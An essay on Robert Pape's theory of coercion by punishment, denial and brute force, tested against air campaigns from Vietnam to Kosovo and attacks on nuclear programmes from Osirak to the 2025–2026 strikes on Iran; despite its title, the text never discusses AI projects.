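# Coercion by punishment and by denial: Pape's theory and the deterrence of AI projects

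## What punishment, denial and brute force mean

Strategists distinguish three ways of using force against a rival's policy: punishment hurts the rival, denial makes its plans fail, and brute force destroys its means of acting. The American air strikes on Libya in 1986 were punishment. They did little to reduce Libya's ability to carry on as before, but they punished it for doing so. In 1972 American bombing achieved denial when it helped to halt a massive conventional offensive by which North Vietnam was trying to conquer the South. Hanoi could no longer advance and agreed to a cease-fire. Israel used brute force in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to set back a weapons programme, presumably without expecting Baghdad to want nuclear weapons any less. The Libyan and Iraqi examples come from Karl Mueller's *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer written for American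 officers around 2000. The Vietnamese one comes from Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which turned the distinction into a theory of air campaigns.

Punishment and denial are both forms of coercion, which means using threats or limited force to get an adversary to choose what the coercer wants while the adversary could still resist. Brute force doesn't depend on the adversary's choice. Much of this vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), in which he wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion* (Sullivan 1995) summarises his distinction as one between taking what the attacker wants and making the other side hand it over. Coercion works only if the victim expects the violence and can avoid it by giving way.

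Coercion can also be classified by what the coercer demands. Deterrence aims to stop an adversary from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, aims to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. (Pape uses "coercion" only for compellence.) Compellence is usually harder. A state that deters can announce its threat and leave the first hostile move to the adversary. To compel, a state must move first and, as Schelling observed, often has to keep up the punishment until the adversary acts. Pape concludes that compellent threats are inherently less credible than deterrent ones. Mueller adds that policy inertia makes compellence harder, because governments tend to keep doing what they are doing.

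Nobody has measured the size of the difference well. Pape cites a comparison by Petersen in which 24 per cent of compellent threats succeeded, against 63 per cent of deterrent ones. The gap disappeared when Petersen controlled for the losses each side expected from a war, and Pape doubts that the two samples were comparable. Success rates for deterrence are also suspect because, if the adversary had little wish to attack, the threat was irrelevant to the outcome but the peace that followed still looks like a success. Mueller thinks this happens often.

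He also prefers to treat deterrence and compellence as two ends of a continuum, because so many demands fall in between. An ultimatum to an army halfway through an invasion can be described equally well as compelling it to stop or deterring it from going further. Pape distinguishes the two more sharply. David Baldwin had argued that analysts simply call the hard cases compellent and the easy ones deterrent, and Pape replies that changing a status quo really does differ from preserving one. Both views can be right if a demand gets harder to enforce the more it requires the adversary to undo.

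### Snyder's two ways to deter

The distinction between punishment and denial originally applied only to deterrence. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, drew it in a 1959 Princeton monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and discussed it at greater length in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). In a review of the later book, Eirik Torsvoll (2017) credits Snyder with being the first to notice the distinction.

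Snyder distinguished between deterrence and defence, which people had conflated. Deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces its capability to do harm. A country may be able to repel an invasion without being able to devastate the invader's homeland, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons made the difference between these two abilities plain. A state can therefore deter in two ways. It can threaten unacceptable damage in retaliation, or it can persuade the attacker that the attack will probably not achieve its aim, for example by stationing troops where they make territory hard to seize.

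On this account, the attacker weighs the prize and the chance of winning it against the damage from the defender's response and the likelihood of that response. Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, uses the 1959 monograph to compare the two kinds of threat. Punishment threatens great damage, which is hard for the attacker to estimate, but the attacker has reason to doubt that the defender will carry it out, since devastating a nuclear-armed enemy invites the same in return. Denial threatens less damage, but the defender is likely to respond and the effects are easier to calculate.

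Yamashita also gives a formula of Alexander George's that shows how the two can balance. Deterrence is likely to hold when

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C the attacker's costs, R the damage it risks and B the gain it hopes for. Say the gain is worth 100. If costs and damage together come to 900, the attacker should hold back as soon as it thinks retaliation more than 10 per cent likely. If they come to 25, the likelihood has to exceed 80 per cent. A dreadful but doubtful threat can therefore deter as well as a mild and nearly certain one. The formula is crude, though. George assumes that an attacker who meets retaliation gains nothing, which suits a successful defence better than a revenge strike on cities after the territory has already fallen.

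Snyder conceded that there is no "absolutely sharp distinction" between punishment and denial. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders. He also used "denial" narrowly, to mean defeating an attack that had not yet begun. Pape widened the term to cover wars in progress and land already taken, so it came to mean thwarting whatever military strategy the target relies on to gain or hold the disputed objective.

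### Mueller's spectrum

Mueller arranges the forms of pressure by whether they act on the adversary's abilities or its will. Destruction, his name for brute force, is at one end and removes the adversary's ability to act, whatever its will. Pure punishment is at the other end and targets the will while leaving the abilities intact. Denial sits between them because it influences the will by acting on the abilities. The adversary comes to believe that it cannot succeed, and sees a choice between surrendering now and surrendering later. Whether an air campaign amounts to denial or destruction can therefore depend more on the adversary's decision than on the bombing. The same strikes on the same targets could be denial if a government gives up because its offensive looks hopeless, or destruction if it fights until it has no army left.

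A single bomb can serve any of the three purposes. If it hits a tank factory, it kills workers and makes the country poorer, which is punishment. It also leaves the army with fewer tanks. That works as denial if the generals tell their government that its planned offensive will now fail, and the government listens. If the government doesn't listen, the army will still be short of tanks when the coercer's own army attacks, which is brute force. Mueller thinks such mixtures are normal in air warfare, because bombing war industry or troops in the field nearly always inflicts pain too, and bombing civilian infrastructure usually does some military harm.

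The type of target does not determine whether an attack is punishment, denial or brute force either. Pape counts the mass killing of soldiers as punishment when the coercer is exploiting a society's sensitivity to casualties. In the Second World War the British bombed German civilians and the Americans concentrated on military-related targets, and he treats both campaigns as coercion because both were attempts to spare the Allies a long land war. Germany did not yield, and the Allies fell back on destruction. Mueller takes from Pape the advice to start with the mechanism, the chain of events that should lead from the attack to the concession, and to choose targets only afterwards.

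Denial and outright victory look alike, so Pape distinguishes them by asking whether the target could still organise military resistance when it gave in. Italy could in September 1943, when the Allies held only a tiny part of the mainland, so its surrender counts as successful coercion even though the Allies had not expected it. Germany no longer could by early May 1945, and Pape counts coercion as a failure when a war ends only with one side's decisive defeat, even if the coercer wins. Schelling's definition was broader and included a victor's bargaining with the defeated. Pape excludes this because, he argues, the victor has by then suffered the full losses of the war, which coercion was meant to avoid.

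Under this rule, denial requires more damage when the target is attempting less. North Vietnam's 1972 offensive was ambitious, so fairly modest losses could undo it. Iraq in 1991 wanted only to hold Kuwait and inflict thousands of casualties on whoever came to take it back, so the coercer had to come close to defeating the Iraqi army to make that plan hopeless.

### Pape's formula

Pape writes the target's decision as an equation:

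R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is the benefit the target hopes to secure by resisting, and p(B) is its chance of securing it. C is the cost of resisting, and p(C) is the chance of having to bear it. The target concedes when R falls below zero. Each coercive strategy changes one of the terms. Punishment raises C. A risk strategy raises p(C) by starting lightly and escalating in steps, so that the target fears worse to come. Denial lowers p(B). Pape holds that the coercer cannot change B, because attachment to territory rests on nationalism and on security needs that change slowly if at all, and a state that is bombing its neighbour can hardly persuade it that the land does not matter.

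If B = 100, p(B) = 0.6 and the expected cost, C × p(C), is 20, resisting is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so the target fights on. To change that, the coercer has to raise the expected cost above 60, three times its present level, by punishment alone, or bring p(B) below 0.2, where the expected benefit equals the expected cost, by denial alone. If B is instead 1,000, as it might be if the coercer demands part of the target's homeland, resisting is worth 580, and the coercer has to raise the expected cost above 600 or bring p(B) below 0.02.

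The higher stakes make both routes ten times as demanding, so any reason to prefer denial has to come from what weapons can do. Denial can in principle reduce the target's chance of success to zero, but there is a limit to the pain a coercer can inflict. If bombing cannot push the expected cost past 100, punishment alone will never move a target with 1,000 at stake. Punishment still helps, because at an expected cost of 100, denial only has to bring p(B) below 0.1. Pape thinks conventional punishment rarely works but nuclear punishment could overwhelm anyone, which is a claim about where that limit lies. Sullivan restates Pape's condition in the same terms and suspects that coercion usually requires both making the target's leaders hopeless about the war and threatening something they value more than the prize they are fighting for.

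Denial works only if futile resistance harms the target. If resistance did no harm, R would equal B × p(B), which can fall to zero but not below it, so the target would never have a positive reason to concede. Pape thinks resistance always does harm, since even when the coercer makes no effort to punish, the target still suffers civilian deaths, economic losses and the expense of military operations. Losses that the target tolerated while it hoped to win become intolerable once it loses that hope.

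The threshold of zero also assumes that the target loses nothing by surrendering except the prize. Pape knows that this is often false, since the victor may depose the government or do much worse. If that extra loss is 30 in the first example, the target concedes only when R drops below −30. Punishment then has to push the expected cost above 90 instead of 60. Denial cannot work if the expected cost stays at 20, because even with p(B) at zero, resisting is worth −20 and surrendering is worth −30. Pape likewise warns that states may fight on in a hopeless military position.

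Mueller's version of the calculation brings this in from the start. He expects coercion to succeed when

B(comply) − C(comply) > P × [B(win) − C(win)] + (1 − P) × [B(lose) − C(lose)]

where P is the probability that resistance succeeds, and each bracket holds the benefits and costs of resisting with that result. Written this way, the comparison leaves the coercer more to work with. A reward for complying raises the left side. A country that vows to wreck its own oilfields before an invader can take them lowers B(win), which Pape treats as fixed. The two men disagree about rewards: Pape regards bribes as trivial beside territorial interests, and Mueller finds them effective and efficient in many cases, at some risk of inviting blackmail later. Part of the disagreement comes from their subjects, since Pape writes about wars over high stakes and Mueller about coercion of every size.

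Both formulas treat the state as a single rational decision-maker. Mueller partly defends this, saying that coercion requires only that the adversary not be completely irrational. But he also warns strategists that an enemy government is a collection of competing interests, and that for some leaders conceding means losing their lives or their political careers. Such leaders may hold out long after resisting has become worse for the country as a whole than conceding.

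### What a threat needs

Every quantity in these formulas is the target's own estimate, so a threat has no effect until it changes those estimates. Mueller lists capability, credibility and communication as the usual requirements, and insists that the target should also know what it gets by complying.

Capability means that the target believes the coercer can do what it threatens. According to Mueller, American theorists wrote little about this because the nuclear strategists among them had more than enough destructive power. For weaker states, capability can be the whole problem, and even the United States lacks enough of it when it uses economic sanctions.

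A threat is credible if the target believes the coercer is willing to carry it out. The target need not be certain, since even a small chance of a nuclear attack may influence it strongly. Denial has an advantage in credibility because its attacks also bring the coercer closer to winning by brute force if the target refuses to yield. A failed punishment campaign leaves the coercer with losses and no gains, and the target can foresee this. Pape worries less about credibility than Snyder did, because in most of Pape's cases the war has already begun and the coercer has little retaliation to fear. Snyder had in mind two nuclear powers at peace.

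Communication is sometimes simple, but a state that tries to send a complicated message through its choice of bombing targets may not be understood. Mueller credits Snyder with the observation that a hidden weapon can defend a country but cannot deter anyone, while a convincing dummy can deter but is useless in a fight. Pape likewise says that military plans that depend on surprise have no coercive value, because they must be kept secret.

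The remaining requirement is assurance that complying will stop or prevent the harm. If the target expects to suffer either way, it has no reason to comply. A coercer can signal this assurance by pausing its attacks to reward a concession or to allow time for talks. It must also leave some of what the target values intact, so that complying can still save something. Pape's extreme case is a society that expects genocide after it surrenders. No threat will make it give in, because it expects surrender to bring the worst harm the coercer could inflict.

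## Pape's evidence from air campaigns and the case against it

Pape tested his theory on 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991, in which one side bombed or threatened to bomb another to extract a serious concession. They run from Germany's raids on Britain in the First World War to the Gulf War, and include unfulfilled threats, such as the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis.

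Pape left out disputes over small stakes, because a target that loses little by complying may comply under hardly any pressure. In 1934, for example, British aircraft bombed Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make their leaders pay a fine of $500 and hand over some caravan raiders. The only people killed were three tribesmen who tried to take apart a dud bomb. He also left out cases where one side had a monopoly of force or where the target may not have recognised the threat.

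The publisher's description of Pape's book mentions "over thirty air campaigns", but Pape counts 40 cases in *Hammer and Anvil*, his 2022 restatement of the theory. The numbers differ because he split seven campaigns into two cases each, when the target's situation changed enough to give its leaders a new decision to make. Iraq's bombing of Iran, for instance, counts as a failure for most of the 1980–88 war and as a success in July 1988.

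Pape rated the target's civilian and military vulnerability in each case. Civilian vulnerability was "high" if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite the best countermeasures, and "very high" at 5 per cent. Military vulnerability depended on whether the target's leaders expected to take or hold the disputed territory. It was "high" if even further mobilisation could not assure success, and "very high" if losing the territory was close to certain. He counted coercion as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

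| Successes out of all cases | Civilian vulnerability high or very high | Civilian vulnerability medium or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vulnerability high or very high | 6 of 8 | 8 of 9 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Military vulnerability medium or lower | 2 of 8 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Total | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Pape's theory matches the outcome in 37 of the 40 cases. In the other three, the target was in a bad military position and still refused: the Spanish Republic in 1939, Britain and France over Poland in the same year, and Germany in 1945. Four of the successes involved nuclear weapons, and Pape explains those four differently. Without them, coercion worked in 12 of the 15 cases with high military vulnerability and in none of the other 21. A third of the attempts in these 36 cases succeeded whether civilian vulnerability was high or low.

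These figures compare the situations that targets were in, so they don't rate each bombing strategy separately. Pape merged risk with punishment because he sees risk as a weaker form of punishment. He also warns that in many cases armies, navies and other instruments contributed to the result. The figures are therefore better evidence that hopeless military prospects make governments concede than that bombing makes those prospects hopeless.

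Pape judged decapitation mainly from the Gulf War, its first real test, and thinks it failed. A government at war does not need constant contact with its armies, can delegate authority in advance, and has too many ways of sending messages for an attacker to cut them all. One Iraqi corps commander said afterwards that he had been in direct contact with Baghdad only once during the war, because he feared interception, not because bombs had cut his lines. In *Hammer and Anvil* he adds the failed strikes on Taliban leaders in October 2001 and on Iraq's leadership in 2003. He allows an exception for terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda in Pakistan, which had little local support and depended on loyalty to particular leaders.

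Pape argues that punishment fails partly because conventional bombs can inflict only limited pain. He estimates that the bombing of Japan, the most devastating campaign of all, killed 900,000 people out of a population of 70 million. Governments also evacuate cities and find substitutes for scarce goods. Bombed civilians tend to become apathetic, or angry with the attacker, and seldom rebel. Surveys in Germany found that 62 per cent of people in unbombed towns had trusted their leaders, compared with 48 per cent in heavily bombed ones. That drop is far from enough to bring down a government whose army is still loyal. Risk campaigns do even worse, because their slow pace gives the target time to adapt, and the target may take restraint as a sign that the attacker will never go much further.

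### Vietnam, 1965–68 and 1972

The United States bombed North Vietnam twice with different results, which makes the two campaigns useful to compare. From 1965 to 1968 Operation Rolling Thunder tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. President Johnson's advisers disagreed about how bombing would do this. The civilians wanted to threaten the North's small industrial base in gradual steps, leaving most of it intact so that the North would still have it to lose. Air force leaders wanted to destroy it quickly. The army's chief of staff and others wanted to cut the flow of men and supplies to the South.

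According to Pape, the administration tried all three. In the spring and summer of 1965 the bombing moved gradually north, and only 3 per cent of the bombs dropped on the Joint Chiefs' list of fixed targets fell on industry. The main effort then shifted to supply routes and fuel, and American aircraft destroyed about 70 per cent of the North's fuel storage. In 1967 they attacked power stations, factories and bridges around Hanoi and Haiphong until few targets remained. The weight of bombs dropped rose from 63,000 tons in 1965 to 226,000 in 1967. Johnson scaled back the campaign in 1968, when the public had turned against the war, and ended it that November without getting the concession he wanted.

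Military officers blamed civilian meddling for the failure, and civilian analysts blamed the military's clumsy execution. Pape thinks each strategy was fairly tested. This matters for his theory because the attack on supply routes was a denial strategy, and it failed too. Guerrillas lived off the population, fought intermittently and needed little fuel or ammunition, so the North could lose most of its fuel stores with hardly any effect on the war.

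By 1972 Hanoi had switched to a conventional invasion, which needed a steady flow of supplies to large forces. That year's American bombing campaigns, Linebacker I and II, were much like Rolling Thunder, but this time air power and the South Vietnamese army together stopped the offensive. Hanoi negotiated and halted its military operations against the South for several years, which Pape calls "at least a modest coercive success". Harsher punishment cannot explain the change, since the 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than Rolling Thunder. Greater American determination cannot explain it either, because American resolve had, if anything, declined.

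But the American demand had also changed. In 1964 a Canadian intermediary told Hanoi to end its support for the insurgents or face devastation. The settlement after Linebacker let the North keep the territory it occupied in the South. A smaller concession is easier to obtain, so the change in Hanoi's military strategy may not explain the whole difference in outcome. Pape could reply that his theory predicts this, because denial makes a target give up only what it has lost hope of getting. American bombing could stop the North's advance but could not drive Northern troops out of the South.

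A later quantitative study supports Pape's view of guerrillas, though it covers the war inside South Vietnam, not the coercion of Hanoi. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky and his co-authors used American ratings of Viet Cong control of each hamlet and found bombing ineffective. According to The Cornell Daily Sun (2011), Pepinsky acknowledged that army officers might have overstated Viet Cong control, but thought the data reliable because the team was interested only in how much the ratings changed.

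### Hammer and anvil

In 1991 American and allied aircraft attacked Iraq for 39 days before the ground offensive to retake Kuwait began (Hinman 2002, *The Politics of Coercion*). By Pape's figures, the air strikes killed over 30,000 Iraqi soldiers and led another 100,000 to desert, which cut the infantry by about a third and left huge gaps in the front line. The strikes also destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment and kept Iraq's mobile reserves from gathering to fill the gaps.

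Pape calls this combination "hammer and anvil". An enemy facing a strong army has to mass its troops to hold a line, and massed troops are easy to bomb. If they scatter to escape the bombing, the opposing army can defeat them piecemeal. Guided weapons made the combination far more effective, because aircraft had rarely been able to hit a tank or a small bridge before. American aircraft used about 15,000 guided weapons against Iraq, at least 9,500 of them on targets in the battle area.

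Iraq barely fits Pape's definition of coercion, because allied troops had to attack and break through before the war ended. He concedes that coercion there spared the United States at most a final round of fighting. In Bosnia in 1995, local forces were the anvil. About 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops attacked a Bosnian Serb army half that size while American aircraft bombed its command posts, units and supply bridges. Serbian leaders negotiated although no bombs fell on Belgrade. Because the bombing and the ground offensive happened together, we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone. In Afghanistan in 2021 there was no anvil, because the government's soldiers deserted en masse, and American air power could not stop the Taliban.

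### What denial costs

Pape writes that denial, even when it succeeds, usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to a finish. The coercer has to pay for forces that could win the war, because only they can convince the target that it would lose. Governments are also slow to see that they are losing, because their officials suppress bad news.

The coercer also has to keep up the pressure until it has a settlement. Pausing to reward a small concession makes sense in a risk campaign, but in a denial campaign it lets the target's army recover. When armistice talks began in Korea in 1951, the United States largely stopped its ground offensives, and Pape blames this for the two further years of negotiation.

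The greatest limitation of denial is that the target must have a military strategy that the coercer can defeat. In *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, Venable and Lukasik (2021) argue that America's potential enemies have learned from the Gulf War not to mass their forces in the open. Venable and Lukasik expect China's air defences to keep American aircraft at a distance, and Russia to rely more on special forces and irregulars. The hammer-and-anvil approach can counter dispersal, but only where a capable army is near enough to attack the scattered forces.

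### Disputes over categories and coding

Air power specialists attacked the book soon after it appeared, and Venable and Lukasik recount their main objections. John Warden, the retired American air force colonel whose ideas Pape treats as the model of decapitation, complained in 1997 that Pape had undervalued decapitation and that many conflicts are about more than territory. Barry Watts thought the theory made war too linear and left too little room for chance and friction. Venable and Lukasik add that the categories overlap. American planners attacked Iraq's electricity supply mainly to disrupt air defences and communications, but were also willing to see civilians suffer. A military headquarters belongs to both the leadership and the armed forces, so bombing it could count as either decapitation or denial.

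Pape handles the overlap by classifying campaigns by their intended mechanism. He acknowledges that he set aside domestic politics and psychology to isolate the military side of coercion. As for individual codings, he calculates that the theory would have to be wrong in more than ten further cases before its record could be attributed to chance at the usual significance threshold. His benchmark is a coin toss, which is lenient because predicting failure every time would have been right in 24 of the 40 cases. The theory was right in 37, which is still much better.

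This protects the result against scattered mistakes but not against a consistent bias. Pape already knew whether leaders had given in when he judged whether they still expected to succeed, and a surrender is evidence that they had lost hope. He also divided campaigns at the points where military prospects shifted. Both could make the link between military vulnerability and concession look stronger than it was.

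In his American air force thesis, *Targeting National Security*, Shrader (1997) re-examined Japan, Vietnam and the 1986 raid on Libya and concluded that denial explained too little to guide strategists. He proposed instead that states become vulnerable to coercion when their security erodes faster than they can restore it. Three cases do not outweigh Pape's forty, but Libya supports Warden's point about territory. The United States wanted Libya to stop supporting terrorism, and it is hard to say what Libyan military strategy the United States would have had to defeat to achieve that.

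Horowitz and Reiter (2001) ran a more demanding statistical test in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*. They collected all attempts at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999 and used probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of success when the others stay the same. The factors included military and civilian vulnerability, the target's type of government, and whether the attacker demanded a change of leadership. Of the 53 attempts, 19 (36 per cent) succeeded, according to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Greater military vulnerability made success more likely, while civilian vulnerability had no measurable effect. This strengthens Pape's main finding, although the two studies are not independent because they cover mostly the same wars.

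### Is denial just limited war?

If denial means showing a state that it will lose, it may be no different from ordinary fighting that stops early. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, uses Clausewitz's account of war to question Pape's premise that coercion and war are fundamentally different. Pape accepts much of this, writing that the best way to win concessions without a decisive victory is to demonstrate the capacity for one. But he still counts a surrender before final defeat as coercion, and Japan's in August 1945 spared many thousands of lives on both sides. That distinction is useful, but it leaves denial with little claim to be a separate and less demanding instrument of policy.

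Nakao (2017), in *Denial vs. Punishment*, presents a mathematical model of war in which both strategies have a role. Two sides start with two military units each, and in every round each side chooses to attack the other's forces, punish the other side, or surrender. Attacks on forces may destroy a unit, while punishment destroys none but hurts the opponent more. Evenly matched opponents attack each other's forces. Once one side is nearly disarmed, the other switches to punishment to hasten its surrender. Denial thus largely decides who wins, and punishment can affect how long the war lasts. The finding about who wins depends heavily on the assumption that punishment never weakens an army. But the model also gives reason for caution when comparing strategies, because how the war is going affects which strategy an attacker chooses.

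### Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop its violent campaign against the Albanian population of Kosovo, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic eventually gave up control of the province. Venable and Lukasik see this as evidence for strategic bombing. The ethnic cleansing accelerated despite attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo. Milosevic became more open to negotiating only after NATO bombed targets deep inside Serbia, which convinced him that it was able and willing to destroy the country's infrastructure. They add that diplomatic and economic pressure played a part.

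Pape admits that Kosovo is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked. But he thinks Milosevic gave in because he feared an invasion backed by air power, which would make this a case of denial. The bombing killed about 500 Serbian civilians, a modest number by historical standards, and attacks on new strategic targets were declining sharply in the final weeks. Meanwhile, NATO was widening roads in Albania and calling up reserves, and it had put over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders.

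He has little direct evidence. He quotes the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who told reporters on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the current peace plan was not carried out. This shows that the threat was known, but not that it moved Milosevic. The case for punishment relies heavily on timing, but preparations for an invasion were under way at the same time. Kosovo therefore weakens the claim that conventional punishment never works against a serious opponent, but it doesn't establish that punishment worked there.

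### Nuclear weapons reverse the finding

Pape expects the opposite when the coercer has nuclear weapons, because punishment is then no longer limited and the vulnerability of civilians decides the outcome. All four nuclear cases on his list ended in concessions: Japan in August 1945, China over Korea in 1953, Britain and France at Suez in 1956, and the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962. In Korea, the main issue still blocking an armistice was the return of Chinese prisoners of war. The United States stepped up its conventional bombing in the spring of 1953 and warned that nuclear attacks would follow, and China accepted the American terms in June.

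There are only four cases, and two of them, Japan and the Soviet Union, cannot be used to separate punishment from denial because Pape rates both as extremely vulnerable militarily as well. The other two are Suez and Korea. Stalin died in March 1953, during the Korean War, and Pape thinks his death made the American threat more credible by reducing the fear of Soviet retaliation. But the new leadership in Moscow might also have made the Communist side more willing to settle, regardless of the American threat.

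In all four cases the coercer was also far stronger in nuclear weapons than its target. Where two states can destroy each other, Pape expects attempts at coercion to be rare and the side with more at stake to prevail, which often means a return to the status quo. In *Hammer and Anvil* he describes how a state in this position can use the risk of escalation by placing a "tripwire" force on the disputed boundary. The force is strong enough to rule out a quick victory, so any attack would start a long conventional war that might turn nuclear. In 1996 Pape thought denial was largely irrelevant to nuclear disputes, but by 2022 he thought it mattered as another source of the danger that both sides want to avoid.

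## Attacks on nuclear programmes, from Osirak to Iran

A state that loses a laboratory can build another deeper underground or in a secret location, and it rarely has a deadline. An attacker trying to stop a weapons programme therefore has to find and defeat every attempt. A defender facing a military offensive has to defeat it only once, because an army that fails to take a city in time may never get another chance.

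Suppose the attacker destroys 80 per cent of attempts before they produce a weapon. A builder who tries once has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, three of them raise the chance to 49 per cent and five to 67 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn, and the builder may run out of money or scientists before the fifth. But a government whose programme has been destroyed can still have good reason to start again.

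An attack can therefore have three separate results: physical damage, delay, and a change in the government's decision to pursue the weapon. Severe damage causes little delay if the state has spares, and a long delay can leave the decision unchanged. An attack may even strengthen the decision. In Pape's equation the coercer cannot change the benefit of resisting, but a nuclear deterrent probably looks more valuable to a government that has just been attacked.

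Delay can still be very valuable if the attacker can use the time. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2026), describes the Allied bombing of launch sites for German V-weapons. The Allies identified 96 large sites in north-western France, and the Germans used no more than two of them. The Germans switched to small, camouflaged sites that bombing hardly affected. By one estimate the attacks delayed the V-weapons by three to six months, which let the Normandy landings go ahead first. Allied troops later overran the launch sites.

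### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it went into operation. Iraq never replaced the reactor and lost its most obvious source of plutonium. It is less clear how much time Iraq lost, because it would have had to get plutonium out of the reactor without French technicians and international inspectors noticing.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to study Iraq's decision to seek a bomb. She found that before the raid Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting, without the organisation or firm political backing that a bomb would need. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb). Khidhir Hamza, a defector from the programme, told CNN in 2003 that it had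 grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Braut-Hegghammer's account does not depend on Hamza's numbers, which are weak evidence of the programme's size because other Iraqi scientists disputed much of what he said.

Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980, and might have expanded its programme even without the Israeli raid. Defenders of the raid argue that an intact reactor could have given Saddam plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both points are fair, but neither suggests that the raid made him want a bomb less.

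The secret programme was also harder to bomb. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, the United States began the 1991 war with two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Those inspectors dismantled the programme under terms that Iraq accepted after its defeat.

Israel had a more lasting success in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. Syria had relied on North Korean help and never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq could not replace its reactor either, but it had the engineers and the money to try a different way of building a bomb.

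### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It took over the equipment controlling the centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and made them run at damaging speeds. In a 2010 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright and his co-authors estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed.

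Within months, Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, while sceptics inside and outside the government noted that enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly holding it back. The official estimate might still be right if Iran would have expanded much faster without the attack, but nobody can observe how fast it would have expanded.

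The Stuxnet worm could not change Iran's decision while the operators mistook its damage for bad engineering. A hidden attack carries no demand, so Stuxnet was brute force rather than coercion. In the nuclear agreement of 2015, by contrast, Iran changed its decision under pressure from sanctions. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and let inspectors check, in return for the removal of sanctions. This change did not last. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits.

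### Comparing many attacks

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined Osirak and other attacks on nuclear facilities, in war and in peace, to see whether each had slowed the target's progress towards a bomb. Some attacks caused delays, chiefly by destroying facilities that the target could not easily replace, while others achieved little.

The same two scholars had assembled data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that states target the programmes that frighten them most, especially those of autocratic governments they have already fought. This makes the results of attacks hard to judge, because the governments attacked are often the ones most determined to build a bomb, and a programme that grows after a raid might have grown anyway. There are also few cases, and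 Iraq accounts for many of them.

### Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran. The United States joined on 22 June and hit its targets with 14 of its largest bunker-buster bombs, according to Zakaria's *Unilateral war won't build a safer world*. Israel's national security adviser had said that strikes alone could not destroy the nuclear programme. Brookings' *Israel strikes Iran* reported that the goal was to pressure Iran into dismantling the programme completely. That was compellence, and it could have worked through denial if Iran concluded that Israel would wreck whatever it rebuilt. Wrecking enrichment plants was also brute force. Israel pursued decapitation by killing senior commanders, and punishment by hitting economic targets.

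The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The possible exception is a plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

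Estimates of the time lost varied widely. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, as did most of the experts Zakaria consulted, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran attack was impressive* gave several years as the best case. All were guesses about how fast Iran could rebuild if it tried. Iran did not agree to dismantle anything. It also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so its enemies knew less about the programme than before.

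### Operation Epic Fury and the failed ceasefire

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in what Washington called Operation Epic Fury. According to the Stimson Center's summary of his goals, President Trump wanted to eliminate Iran's ballistic missiles, "annihilate" its navy, end its ability to support allied armed groups and make sure that it never got a nuclear weapon. These were mainly goals to be achieved by brute force. The opening strikes also used decapitation, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials. O'Hanlon and Talmadge (2026), in *After the strike*, thought that Trump aspired to overthrow the whole regime.

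A few days later Trump demanded "unconditional surrender", which gave Iran's leaders little reason to yield. The regime survived and moved to take control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. A ceasefire in April ended about six weeks of heavy bombing, but by 8 June Iran and Israel were striking each other's territory again, as Pape noted in *Day 100* (2026). Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum. Under its terms, as reported in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and the strait would reopen.

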